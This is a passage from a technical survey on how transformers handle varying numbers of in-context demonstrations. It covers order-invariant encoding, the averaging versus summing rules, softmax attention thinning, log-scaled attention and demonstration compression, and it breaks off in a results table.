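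To derive the extra term, He and Xing treat the effect of the code as adding a linear function Δw · x to the prediction, and assume that the length of Δw is at most C at every example count. The complexity of such functions on m queries is C √(d / m). This assumption, which the proof does not establish for trained networks, is why the extra term does not shrink as t grows. If the code had a smaller effect on longer prompts, the term would be smaller too. The result is also an upper bound, so a higher value does not by itself imply a larger error.

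He and Xing also ran a simulation with d = 5 and 309 fixed training prompts, repeated with six random seeds. They tested each network at the example count it was trained on. The table shows the average gap at some of the counts. Always answering zero has an expected error of 1 on this scale.

| Demonstrations | No code | Trainable code | RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.61 | 2.01 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 1.47 | 1.76 | 1.50 |
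| 15 | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The gap was larger with the trainable code than with no code at every demonstration count. From 12 demonstrations onwards, the difference stayed between 0.10 and 0.16, as expected from a term that does not shrink with prompt length. However, none of the networks had learned the task well. Error on new prompts is at least as large as the gap, so it was at least 0.66 with 30 demonstrations, where least squares makes no error.

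The small training set also makes the extra term much larger than in the usual test bed. With d = 5 and m = 309, √(d / m) is 0.13. Garg and colleagues trained on about 32 million prompts with d = 20, which gives 0.0008. Unless C is very large, the extra term cannot explain the much larger failures past the training length in that setting. He and Xing did not test their networks on prompts longer than those used in training, so their simulation does not test example-count generalisation either.

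The theorem applies only to a fully trainable position code, so it doesn't cover fixed relative-position biases such as ALiBi. He and Xing argue that a code with no trainable parameters, such as RoPE, adds almost nothing to the complexity. In their simulation, RoPE's gap was close to the gap with no code, except at 20 demonstrations. Their format also joins x and y already, which removes the one useful function of a position code. The analysis is therefore a reason to avoid a learned position table between demonstrations, but not to remove all position information.

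### Language models and the placement of demonstrations

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested whether language models are sensitive to where demonstrations appear in a prompt. They used ten open models with about 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and eight tasks, including classification, question answering, arithmetic and summarising. Each prompt contained the same five demonstrations in the same order. They placed this block at the start or end of the system prompt (the general instructions that precede the user's message), at the start of the user's message, or at the end of the user's message, after the question.

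Placing the block of demonstrations early usually worked best. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, putting it at the start of the system prompt raised accuracy by an average of 18 points across all models, compared with no demonstrations. In question-answering tasks, moving the block from its usual place at the start of the user's message to after the question changed more than 30% of the answers without improving accuracy. On a news classification task, one placement changed 45.5% of the answers from the smallest model, Qwen-1.5B.

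Larger models were generally less sensitive, but on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, moving the block of demonstrations changed more than 90% of the outputs of nearly every model. The best placement also varied, and on one science benchmark the largest Qwen model did slightly better with the demonstrations after the question. Cobbina and Zhou give the largest effect on accuracy as 6, 20 and 50 points in different parts of the paper, so the number of changed answers is better evidence than any single accuracy figure.

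The experiment does not test order invariance directly, because it never shuffles the demonstrations. Moving the whole block also changes its distance from the question and whether it is in the system prompt or the user's message. Cobbina and Zhou cite earlier work in which reordering the demonstrations moved accuracy by about 15 points in either direction on reasoning tasks. Other studies found that some orders brought accuracy close to chance and that models tend to repeat the label of the last demonstration. Order thus adds variance to language models' predictions that could be avoided when the demonstrations are exchangeable. Two methods try to remove this variance without losing accuracy elsewhere by encoding demonstrations separately.

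### SAICL: retraining a model to encode demonstrations separately

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling In-Context Demonstrations with Structured Attention*, built order invariance into a language model. Their method, SAICL, changes the encoder's attention in T5, a model whose encoder reads the prompt without a causal mask and whose decoder writes the answer.

1. The tokens of each demonstration attend only to that demonstration and to the query.
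2. The tokens of the query attend to the whole prompt.
3. T5's learned distance bias applies only to pairs of tokens within the same demonstration or within the query. Scores between the query and a demonstration contain no position term.

If every demonstration and the query had one token each, the encoder would compute

output of demonstration i = (exp(sᵢᵢ) vᵢ + exp(sᵢ₀) v₀) / (exp(sᵢᵢ) + exp(sᵢ₀))

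output of the query = Σⱼ exp(s₀ⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(s₀ⱼ)

where index 0 stands for the query and the sums run over the query and all the demonstrations. The first formula involves no other demonstration. The second is a sum over all of them, so shuffling them changes nothing.

Demonstrations can still influence each other through the query. In one layer, the query attends to all the demonstrations. In the next, each demonstration attends to the updated query, which carries information from the others. Because the query's vector has a fixed size, this route can carry less information than direct attention between demonstrations.

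SAICL's attention computation grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations. With k demonstrations and a query, each L tokens long, full attention computes (k + 1)² L² scores and SAICL computes (3k + 1) L². For 64 demonstrations, that is 22 times fewer. The measured speedup was smaller, up to 3.4 times for 64 demonstrations and 6.3 times for 128. Cai and colleagues suspect that their implementation has a fixed overhead, which matters most in short prompts.

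The new attention pattern requires further training, so the researchers fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 on prompts from many source tasks and tested it on unseen tasks. They used a "channel" format, in which each demonstration gives the answer before the input and the model scores how likely the test input is given each possible answer. The part of the prompt that attends to everything is therefore a candidate answer, and only the decoder handles the test input.

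They compared SAICL with full attention and with Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which encodes each demonstration with its own copy of the query and combines them only in the decoder. The table shows scores on HR→LR, the setting they consider most representative, where models train on tasks with plenty of data and are tested on tasks with little. The scores cover test tasks from unfamiliar domains such as medicine and finance, and are averaged over five random sets of demonstrations.

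| Encoder | 16 demonstrations | 64 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 53.2 | 54.7 |
| FiD | 49.8 | 55.3 |
| SAICL | 49.0 | 57.4 |

SAICL scored 4.2 points below full attention with 16 demonstrations and 2.7 points above it with 64. The same pattern holds across the seven training and test combinations, each scored on all test tasks and on those from unfamiliar domains. SAICL beat full attention in 4 of these 14 comparisons with 16 demonstrations and in 9 with 64. Results varied widely, though. When models were trained without classification tasks and tested on classification in unfamiliar domains, SAICL scored 48.9 with 64 demonstrations, compared with 54.0 for full attention.

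This table does not measure example-count generalisation, because each model was tested with the same number of demonstrations it was trained with. Moving from 16 to 64 demonstrations changes both the training and the prompt. The counts are also upper limits, because Cai and colleagues capped the length of each prompt. A prompt in the 64-demonstration column could hold as few as 16, although most tasks came close to the full number.

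In a separate experiment, Cai and colleagues trained SAICL and FiD models with 16 or 64 demonstrations and tested them with up to hundreds. Scores generally rose with the number of demonstrations, and SAICL gained 13.8% in relative terms between 16 and 256. Models trained with 64 demonstrations did better than those trained with 16 whenever the test prompt had at least 16. The researchers describe continuous gains in their abstract, but they write in their discussion that the effect "saturates quickly" once the test count exceeds the training count. SAICL has no unfamiliar positions, so something else must limit it. They leave open how to fix this, and they have no matching curve for full attention because it ran out of memory.

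Splitting the demonstrations into groups, each with its own prompt, and averaging the models' raw scores for each answer improved results further. SAICL reached 60.8 with 512 demonstrations in eight groups of 64, which kept each prompt within the larger training count. Full attention reached 59.4 with 64 demonstrations in eight groups of eight, above the 57.4 that SAICL scored with 64 in a single prompt. Both results depend on how the demonstrations are grouped, so the method is not exactly order-invariant. They also suggest that much of SAICL's advantage over full attention at 64 demonstrations disappears when full attention processes them in small groups.

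### Structured Prompting: separate encoding without retraining

Hao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Structured Prompting*, applied the same idea to ordinary decoder-only language models without changing their weights. Many models at the time had 2,048-token windows, which held 5 to 100 demonstrations of typical tasks. Structured prompting can use up to about 1,000 demonstrations and has four steps.

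1. Divide the N demonstrations at random into M groups, each short enough for the model's window.
2. Run the model on each group separately and store the keys and values of every layer.
3. Number the tokens so that all the groups end at the same index, and number the test input from the next index.
4. Let the test input attend to the stored keys and values of all the groups and to itself.

Hao and colleagues call the numbering in step 3 right alignment. It numbers every group as if it came directly before the test input, so no index or distance exceeds the model's window, however many groups there are. This avoids the failures that occur when prompts extend past the trained positions. Without alignment, groups of different lengths would end at different distances from the test input. Removing it lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 72.5% to 70.9% for the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model,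 which uses ALiBi, but by only 0.2 points for another model of similar size.

Softmax creates a further problem in step 4, because more groups leave less attention for the test input. Suppose the exponentiated scores add up to 3 over each group and to 1 over the test input. With one group, the test input gives itself 1/4 of the attention. With ten groups, this share falls to 1/31, a value that may never have occurred in training. Hao and colleagues therefore multiply the test input's own exponentiated scores by M, which restores the share to 10/40, or 1/4. Accuracy dropped sharply without this correction, and multiplying by M worked better than multiplying by nearby values.

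The computation needed for encoding falls from about N² to N²/M. Accuracy also rose, but only slightly on large models. The table shows results for the 176-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, averaged over ten tasks, and for TREC, which involves classifying questions by the type of answer they ask for. A full window holds 116 TREC demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Average accuracy, ten tasks | TREC |
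|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 14.4 |
| A quarter of a window | 68.9 | 51.8 |
| Half a window | 70.9 | 61.2 |
| One full window | 75.9 | 88.6 |
| Three groups | 76.9 | 91.0 |
| Five groups | 77.4 | 89.7 |

Going from a quarter of a window to a full one added 7 points on average, while going from one full window to five added 1.5. Extra demonstrations usually bring diminishing returns, so the small gain does not show by itself that the model failed to use them. The larger benefit was consistency. With one window, accuracy varied with the choice and order of demonstrations, and on most tasks it varied less with five windows. On models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, classification tasks gained more from extra demonstrations than multiple-choice tasks did. The method brought almost no gain on Natural Questions, where the model has to answer factual questions from memory.

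Structured Prompting is not order-invariant, because the model still reads the demonstrations within each group in sequence. Putting one demonstration in each group would make it invariant. Hao and colleagues found that this worked for a model with 1.3 billion parameters but not for one with 13 billion. They suggest that larger models gain more from reading demonstrations one after another. Another likely factor they raise is that language models train only on sequential text.

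SAICL avoids this mismatch by retraining the model on the new attention pattern, which requires fine-tuning on a large collection of tasks. It achieves order invariance by changing the model, while Structured Prompting keeps an existing model and is not exactly order-invariant. In Structured Prompting, longer groups generally gave better accuracy when the number of demonstrations was fixed. Hao and colleagues conclude that the underlying problem is that language models handle long sequences poorly. They expect that if models could extrapolate well, the only benefit of separate groups would be saving memory.

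## Sums, averages and thinning attention as the example count grows

SAICL keeps every position within the trained range, yet its gains tailed off once a prompt had more demonstrations than the training prompts. The example count can also cause problems on its own. Attention takes a weighted sum over demonstrations, and their number affects both the size of the sum and the weight on each term.

### One step of gradient descent

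As Abedsoltan and colleagues showed, a single attention layer can make the prediction that a linear model would make after one step of gradient descent, up to a scale factor. The right scale factor depends on the example count. In regression with exact answers, d-dimensional Gaussian inputs and n demonstrations, one step from zero gives the estimate

ŵ = γ × (1/n) Σ xᵢyᵢ

where γ is the step size. Because yᵢ = xᵢ · w, the estimate equals γSw, where S = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ. On average, S is the identity matrix and S² is 1 + (d + 1)/n times the identity. The excess over one comes from the randomness of the inputs. The expected squared error, on the scale where always answering zero scores 1, is therefore

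1 − 2γ + γ² (1 + (d + 1)/n)

This error is smallest at γ = n/(n + d + 1), where it equals (d + 1)/(n + d + 1). With d = 20 and n = 40 demonstrations, the best γ is 40/61, or 0.656, and the error is 0.344.

A network trained only on 40-demonstration prompts could implement this rule by multiplying either the average of the terms xᵢyᵢ by 0.656 or their sum by 1/61. The two methods agree only at 40 demonstrations.

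| Demonstrations | Best γ for that count | Average × 0.656 | Sum × 1/61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.677 | 1.02 | 0.755 |
| 20 | 0.512 | 0.570 | 0.565 |
| 40 | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.344 |
| 100 | 0.174 | 0.209 | 0.973 |
| 200 | 0.095 | 0.164 | 6.32 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.119 | grows without limit |

With ten demonstrations or fewer, the average does worse than always answering zero, because a few random inputs give a noisy estimate that needs more shrinking. On long prompts it keeps improving, but its error levels off at 0.119. By then S is almost exactly the identity, so the estimate should no longer be shrunk, but the network still multiplies it by 0.656.

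The sum works better on short prompts, since fewer terms give a smaller estimate. On long prompts the estimate becomes too large. The sum's error is lowest at about 50 demonstrations and rises above 1 after 101. Lin and colleagues saw NoPE's error rise similarly from about twice the training length, although this does not establish that their network was summing.

*Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs* (2025) tested transformers on two tasks that require a total, predicting the sum of a sequence and predicting its length. Training on longer sequences reduced the error, but the test loss still rose with length.

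### What a single training count leaves open

A softmax head can behave like either rule, or follow a third that is right at every count. Suppose a prompt begins with a start token whose value vector is zero, and each demonstration has xᵢyᵢ as its value. If every demonstration has a score of 0 and the start token has a score of log 21, or about 3.04, the softmax gives each demonstration the weight

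1 / (n + 21)

With d = 20, this is exactly the best weight for any n, because γ/n = 1/(n + d + 1). If the start token's score were much higher, it would take nearly all the attention, and each demonstration's weight would hardly change with n, as in a sum. If its score were very low, the head would compute a plain average.

All three heads can give the same answer at 40 demonstrations if a later layer rescales the output, so training at that count alone does not favour the head that works at other counts. Training on a range of counts does, but the network must be able to adjust its scaling to the count. If it can only multiply the average by a fixed factor γ, the best compromise over 1 to 40 demonstrations is γ = 0.308. The error is then close to the best possible at ten demonstrations, but it is 0.53 at 40 and 0.49 at 200, much worse than after training at 40 alone.

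### Theory of mismatched example counts

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that training can lead to the averaging rule. They studied one layer of linear attention, which omits the softmax, and trained it by gradient descent with infinitely small steps on prompts with N demonstrations. From a suitable random start, the layer ends up multiplying the average of the demonstrations by N/(N + d + 1), at least when the input entries are independent and have equal variance. For a test prompt with n demonstrations, their error formula then becomes

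γ² [ (d + 1)/n + ((d + 1)/N)² ]

on the same scale, with γ fixed by N. The first term shrinks as the test prompt grows. The second depends only on the training count, so no number of test demonstrations can remove it. Longer training prompts reduce it quickly: with d = 20, the error that remains in an unlimited prompt falls from 0.119 after training at 40 demonstrations to 0.030 after training at 100.

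In *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023) added noise to the answers and let some input directions vary more than others. If the entries of w have variance ψ² and the noise has variance σ², the best factor for independent inputs of unit variance is N/(N + d + 1 + σ²/ψ²), so more noise requires more shrinking. They compared the trained layer with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large estimates. Ridge regression with the right penalty is the best possible predictor for this task. Its shrinkage adapts to the demonstrations in the prompt, while the trained layer keeps the shrinkage that suited N demonstrations.

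When the test count is close to N, the layer's error matches that of ridge regression up to constant factors, but only if the noise is at least comparable to the signal. With noise-free answers, the one-step rule has an error of 0.344 at 40 demonstrations, while least squares has none.

Wu and colleagues also compared the trained layer's error with that of ridge regression when both are tested on n demonstrations, far fewer than N. The gap depends on how unevenly the inputs vary. If the variance of the i-th input direction falls as 1/iᵃ, the error of ridge regression is proportional to n^(1/a) / n, and that of the trained layer to N^(1/a) / n. With a = 2, a layer trained at 400 demonstrations and tested at 100 has roughly twice the error of ridge regression, ignoring constant factors. If the variance halves from one direction to the next, the ratio of the errors is only log N / log n, or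 about 1.3 for the same counts.

On prompts much longer than N, their formula leaves an error that does not vanish. In the 1/iᵃ case, this error is of the same order as that of ridge regression with N demonstrations, so supplying ten times as many demonstrations reduces it by little more than a constant factor. This produces the flat curve of partial failure even without unfamiliar positions.

*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* shows by exact analysis that longer test prompts only lower the error and shorter ones can only raise it. The randomness of the inputs acts as noise there too. The formula contains an effective noise level equal to the answer noise plus the average variance of the hidden rule's entries, divided by the number of training demonstrations per input dimension. All three analyses divide by the number of demonstrations in the prompt,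 which rules out the exploding error of the sum, so their reassuring result for long prompts applies to networks that average.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) returned to softmax attention in *In-Context Learning with Representations*. They trained a one-layer network with several heads on combinations of m fixed basis functions, and proved that it learns a form of ridge regression. The ridge penalty depends on N, the number of examples in each training prompt, and the network underfits when N is below m and overfits when N is above m. The theorem covers the effect of a poorly matched penalty, but not a change in the number of examples between training and testing, because both use the same N.

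For networks with more layers, the evidence on short prompts comes from experiments. The networks that Liu and colleagues trained on prompts with 45 or more demonstrations did worse on prompts with fewer than about 20, even without a position code, as the averaging rule would. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports that a transformer trained on 50-symbol texts from two artificial grammars could still identify the right grammar from slightly shorter texts but did worse on very short ones. Part of that loss is unavoidable, since a short text contains less evidence about its grammar.

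### How far trained networks resemble the one-step rule

Networks with many layers do far better than one-step rules. At 20 demonstrations, the 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues had an error of 0.02, compared with 0.512 for the best one-step rule. The transformer also trained on every demonstration count from zero to 40, so it had to learn an adjustment for short prompts.

A closer analogy is a network in which each layer performs one more gradient step. In a direction that S stretches by a factor λ, a step of size η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηλ, so the error shrinks if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1. With d = 20 and η = 0.5, the error shrinks in every direction at 40 demonstrations, where λ ranges from roughly 0.09 to 2.9. At ten demonstrations, λ reaches about 5.8, and the error in the most stretched direction grows 1.9-fold at every step. At 200 demonstrations, λ lies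 between about 0.5 and 1.7, so the steps converge faster than in training.

Extra layers thus remove the averaging rule's floor on long prompts but worsen its failure on short ones. A network that sums has trouble with long prompts instead. At 200 demonstrations its effective step size is 2.5, and the error in the most stretched direction more than triples at each step.

Trained networks need not use gradient steps. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) describes a small network that learned the least-squares solution. It does the necessary division with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales each token's vector to a fixed size. This is weak evidence about unfamiliar example counts, because the construction assumes many demonstrations and the network accepts only one example count, since its last layer has separate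 weights for every place in the prompt.

The one-step rule assumes that inputs have the same spread as in training. If every input doubles, S and the estimate of w both quadruple. Zhang and colleagues found that larger transformers with softmax attention were more robust to such changes than the theory's single layer, especially after training on inputs of varying spread. The one-step rule therefore explains how the example count can cause a failure, but it poorly predicts how large the failure will be in a deeper network.

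### How softmax attention thins

Some prompts have one demonstration that matters much more than the rest, such as the only earlier case of a rare class. Suppose its attention score is 4 points above all the others, which have equal scores. By the rule that Singh and colleagues derived for copying, its weight among n demonstrations is

e⁴ / (e⁴ + n − 1)

If an attention head scores the relevant demonstration 4 points above each of the others, softmax gives that demonstration 0.86 of the attention among 10 demonstrations, 0.36 among 100 and 0.05 among 1,000. The head still ranks the right demonstration first, but with 1,000 demonstrations its output is mostly an average of irrelevant ones. To keep half the attention on the relevant demonstration, its advantage must be log(n − 1), which is 2.2 points for 10 demonstrations, 4.6 for 100 and 6.9 for 1,000.

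Training on at most ten demonstrations puts little pressure on a network to learn a score advantage above 4, since an advantage of 4 already gives 86% of the attention. Structured Prompting corrects for M groups by multiplying the test input's exponentiated scores by M, which is the same as adding log M to each score. This works when the designer knows in advance which tokens need protecting.

Thinning is harmless if the number of relevant demonstrations grows in proportion to the total. Ten relevant demonstrations among 100 together receive 0.86 of the attention, the same as one among ten. In regression every demonstration is relevant, so a good predictor should spread its attention. Thinning is therefore most serious when the model has to look up a rare case in a long prompt.

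Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, proved a version of this effect for a one-layer softmax transformer without a position code. The network has to track a state through a list of actions, writing down each intermediate state. In one family of tasks, exactly one action leads from any state to any other, as with turning a dial. Attention then concentrates sharply on the right action, and a network trained on short problems can solve much longer ones. In the other family, the actions are permutations, and many of them lead from one state to the same next state. These distractors dilute the attention, and the network generalises only to a constant multiple of its training length. Experiments showed the same split, and since neither network had a position code, the difference came from the task.

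### Scaling scores with the example count

If the necessary advantage grows like log n, multiplying every score by log n should preserve it. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) proposed this for the task of deciding whether the first symbol of a string is a 1. With the scaling, a transformer can solve the task with an arbitrarily small loss at any length. In translation, scaling significantly improved the results when the training sentences had at most 20 tokens and the test sentences had more, but it had no significant effect when both sets had the same mix of lengths.

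Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, first let training choose the scaling. A language model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for every context size up to 1,024 tokens, and the multipliers closely followed a straight line in log n. Nakanishi then fixed the form, replacing each score z with

s × log n × z

where each head learns its own s. The weight of the highest-scoring token now tends to 1 as n grows if it leads the next by more than 1/s. If all the scores lie within 1/s of each other, no token's weight tends to 1, and attention stays spread out. With s = 0.434, for example, the scores at n = 10 are the same as before. The demonstration with a 4-point advantage then has a weight of 0.86 among 10 demonstrations, 0.97 among 100 and 0.99 among 1,000.

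Nakanishi trained several versions on 1,024-token sequences and tested them on up to 20,000 tokens. The scaled models had much lower loss than the ordinary model up to about ten times the training length, and could find a planted fact fairly reliably at that length. Nakanishi tested all the models with a RoPE base 50 times larger than in training, which made the ordinary model worse even on short contexts, so part of the scaled models' advantage is that they were less affected by that change. A version with an added constant, s log n + b, reached the lowest training loss but did worse on long contexts.

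The scaling works best if the model trains with it. When Nakanishi inserted it into an already trained model, the model performed worse on short contexts. Nakanishi chose the starting value of s, 0.168, so that the average multiplier over the training lengths was 1. At ten tokens the multiplier is 0.39, which makes attention much flatter than the model had learned to use. A model that switched to scaling for the last 25,000 of 200,000 training steps performed nearly as well as one that had used it throughout.

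Multiplying all scores also magnifies small differences between equally useful demonstrations. Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations triples log n, so a score difference of 0.5 between two demonstrations becomes 1.5, and the ratio of their attention weights rises from 1.6 to 4.5. A head that should average over all demonstrations would then rely on fewer of them. A learned s can limit this, but each head uses the same s for every query.

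Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, made the multiplier depend on the query as well. TabICLv2 is a transformer with about 28 million parameters that predicts a missing column of a table, treating each labelled row as a demonstration. Its scaling multiplies each entry of the query vector q by two factors:

q′ = q × f(log n) × (1 + tanh g(q))

Both f and g are small trained networks. The first factor depends on the number of labelled rows, and the second, between 0 and 2, sharpens or softens attention for each query.

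Qu and colleagues tested for thinning by placing a single labelled point, the anchor, near four clusters of points from other classes. The model had to classify 20 test points close to the anchor as the other clusters grew to 15,000 points. With ordinary softmax, attention flattened and accuracy collapsed. With Nakanishi's scaling, accuracy fell substantially at the largest sizes. With the query-dependent version, accuracy stayed at 100%, although these models had trained on tables of only 1,024 rows.

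In an ablation on 60 real tabular datasets, adding query-dependent scaling raised the model's Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, by about 100 points. A lead of that size corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. Including the labels earlier in the network and changing the training algorithm each brought a similar gain, and a better source of synthetic training data brought a larger one.

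However, the ablation gives only limited evidence of example-count generalisation. The models were trained on up to about 920 labelled rows and tested with at most 2,048, little more than twice as many. Some of the gain may also come from better predictions within the training range.

### Training on varied counts

TabICLv2 also shows how much training on larger example counts helps beyond the scaling. Qu and colleagues trained it in three stages on synthetic tables and ranked it against competing methods after each one. The table gives its average rank on real datasets with more than 10,000 rows, where lower is better.

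| Stage | Rows per training table | Training steps | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 500,000 | 14.91 |
| 2 | 400 to 10,240 | 40,000 | 5.50 |
| 3 | 400 to 60,000 | 10,000 | 4.71 |

The model had the query-dependent scaling from the start, yet after the first stage it was only about level with XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, which ranked 14.60. Most of the improvement on large tables came with the second stage. The later stages added training steps as well as rows, so the ranks do not isolate the effect of row count, but those two stages together used only 4.5 of the 24.5 GPU-days. The model's predecessor, *TabICL* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025), also trained on tables that grew from about 1,000 to 60,000 rows, and it could process tables of up to 500,000 rows.

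Training for longer at a single length can worsen performance on longer sequences. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, trained language models with 400 million parameters on 2,000-token sequences and tested them on longer ones throughout training. With weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, performance on longer sequences peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, it peaked at about 44,000 steps, with a 55% higher score on a long-context benchmark, but by the end of training the score had fallen to almost half its maximum.

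Dropout, which sets random entries of the internal vectors to zero during training, substantially reduced this overfitting to the training length. Its position mattered because implementations usually apply it before a normalisation step, which makes the average input to the next layer smaller in training than in use. Moving it after the normalisation removed that mismatch.

Vasylenko and colleagues then took a SmolLM3 checkpoint trained on 4,000-token sequences, restricted its RoPE layers to a window of that size and continued training at the same length with dropout. The resulting model found a planted item perfectly in prompts 64 times as long. That is a retrieval test, so the result is weak evidence about averaging over thousands of demonstrations.

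## Compressing demonstrations into fewer vectors

Demonstration compression replaces the demonstration tokens with fewer vectors before the query attends to them. SAICL and Structured Prompting encode demonstrations separately but keep a key and a value for every token, whereas a compressor discards most of these.

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 demonstrations of 50 tokens each, or 50,000 tokens. If a compressor turns each demonstration into one vector, the demonstrations take up only 1,000 positions, and the earliest is 1,000 positions from the query instead of 50,000. These positions are all within the training range of a model trained on 8,000-token prompts. But there are still 1,000 examples, so a sum over them can still grow too large, and attention can still spread too thinly across them.

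Alternatively, the demonstrations can be compressed into a fixed number of vectors, such as 100, regardless of how many there are. The query then attends to 100 vectors whether the prompt held 100 demonstrations or 1,000, so neither the length of its context nor the number of items in it changes. However, each vector has to represent more demonstrations as the prompt grows.

Whether compressing demonstrations into a fixed number of vectors loses important information depends on the task. In regression with d = 20, least squares needs only the sums of xᵢxᵢᵀ and xᵢyᵢ, which together contain 230 distinct numbers. A thousand demonstrations contain 21,000 numbers, and a compressor could reduce them to those 230 without changing the prediction. But if each demonstration pairs a name with an unrelated phone number, and the query can be any of the names, a summary of fixed size will lose some of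 the pairs once the list is long enough.

Compression can also move the length problem to the compressor instead of solving it. A compressor that reads the whole prompt as one sequence may fail at unfamiliar lengths, just as the original model would. Compressing each demonstration separately avoids this.

### Pooling distant text: EVALM

*In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2023) introduced EVALM, an early attempt to make room for many demonstrations. This language model summarises distant text and was trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, four times the usual window at the time.

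1. The model divides the prompt into chunks of c tokens.
2. Tokens in the current chunk keep their own keys and values.
3. When a chunk is full, a small attention operation followed by pooling compresses its keys and values, at a rate of about c to one.
4. Each new token attends to the summaries of earlier chunks and to the tokens of its own chunk.

Chunk boundaries fall at regular intervals, so one summary can mix the end of one demonstration with the start of the next. The number of summaries also grows with the prompt, though c times more slowly than the number of tokens.

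EVALM learns a table of M position vectors and gives token i the vector with index i mod M. Every token therefore gets a trained vector, whereas an ordinary table has none for positions past its end. The drawback is that tokens M places apart get the same position vector.

The researchers compared EVALM with OPT models of similar size and design on ten datasets covering tasks such as sentiment, topic classification and reading comprehension. The OPT models have a 2,048-token window. The researchers tried between 1 and 2,000 demonstrations and chose the best number for each dataset on separate validation data. They also fine-tuned a version of EVALM on prompts that packed as many demonstrations as possible into 8,192 tokens. The table shows averages for the 1.3-billion-parameter models.

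| Model | Accuracy, no demonstrations | Best accuracy | Demonstrations at the best | Tokens at the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 48.1 | 55.3 | 14 | 665 |
| EVALM | 49.6 | 57.0 | 152 | 7,337 |
| EVALM, fine-tuned on many examples | 47.8 | 59.4 | 269 | 12,558 |

The paper's reported gain of 4.1 points is the difference between 59.4 and 55.3. Without the fine-tuning, demonstrations raised EVALM's accuracy by about 7 points, the same as for OPT, although EVALM used ten times as many demonstrations. Most of the extra benefit from demonstrations therefore came from fine-tuning on prompts with many examples. The models also differ in context window, attention, positional encoding and training data, and no test isolates the effect of pooling.

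The average best length, about 12,600 tokens, is one and a half times the training length. The paper's figure of 256,000 tokens is the longest input that EVALM could encode on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The accuracy tests stopped at 2,000 demonstrations, which take about 58,000 tokens on one sentiment dataset. On two other datasets, the 350-million-parameter model's accuracy without many-example fine-tuning peaked within 128 demonstrations, or about 2,000 tokens, and then fell quickly, well within the range of the model's pretraining. Fine-tuning on 16,384-token prompts moved the peak to 768 demonstrations, or about 15,000 tokens, and accuracy dropped rapidly near 20,000 tokens.

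Choosing demonstrations carefully helped more than including more of them. On five of the datasets, OPT averaged 64.7 when its demonstrations were the training examples most similar to each test input, compared with 50.0 when they were chosen randomly. The fine-tuned EVALM averaged 55.2 with hundreds of demonstrations. However, selection requires the model to process a new set of demonstrations for each query, whereas it can compress a fixed set once and reuse the result.

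### Learned summary vectors and the fewer-demonstrations baseline

A compressor can also learn to summarise text in a fixed number of vectors. ICAE, the in-context autoencoder, copies the language model and adds small trainable matrices to the copy's attention layers. The copy reads the text followed by m learned "memory" tokens, and its output vectors for those tokens become the summary. The original model, with its weights unchanged, receives the summary in place of the text.

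Khatri, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning*, tested this design on long prompts of demonstrations. They compared it with a baseline that needs no compressor and, for a budget of m vectors, uses only as many complete demonstrations as fit in m tokens. With Mistral-7B, 6,000 tokens of demonstrations and a budget of 768 vectors, ICAE did far worse than the baseline. Its accuracy improved as the researchers made more of the compressor trainable. ICAE++, a version that trains the whole attention module, came close to the baseline on the task they used for this comparison.

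With an ordinary prompt, each layer of a transformer can attend to its own representation of the demonstrations. MemCom similarly gives each layer its own summary, whereas ICAE passes on only the output of its last layer.

1. One copy of the model reads the demonstrations and produces vectors at every layer.
2. A second copy processes m memory tokens. At each layer, an extra attention head lets them gather information from the first copy's vectors at the same layer.
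3. The results at layer i serve as the context for layer i of the original model, which reads the query and answers.

Khatri and colleagues trained the compressor on ordinary web text, not on demonstrations. They cut each 8,000-token sequence at a random point near the 6,000th token, compressed the first part and trained the compressor to help the frozen model predict the second. They first trained only the new attention heads and memory tokens, then both copies in full, using about 80 billion tokens in each stage.

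The five classification tasks have 6 to 151 labels, and each demonstration takes 20 to 27 tokens. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy averaged over the tasks, with MemCom measured after both rounds of training. With all 6,000 tokens uncompressed, the average is 85.6.

| Budget | Fewer demonstrations | ICAE++ | MemCom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (3 times smaller) | 79.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| 1,000 (6 times smaller) | 72.9 | 76.5 | 80.7 |
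| 768 (8 times smaller) | 69.6 | 75.6 | 81.0 |

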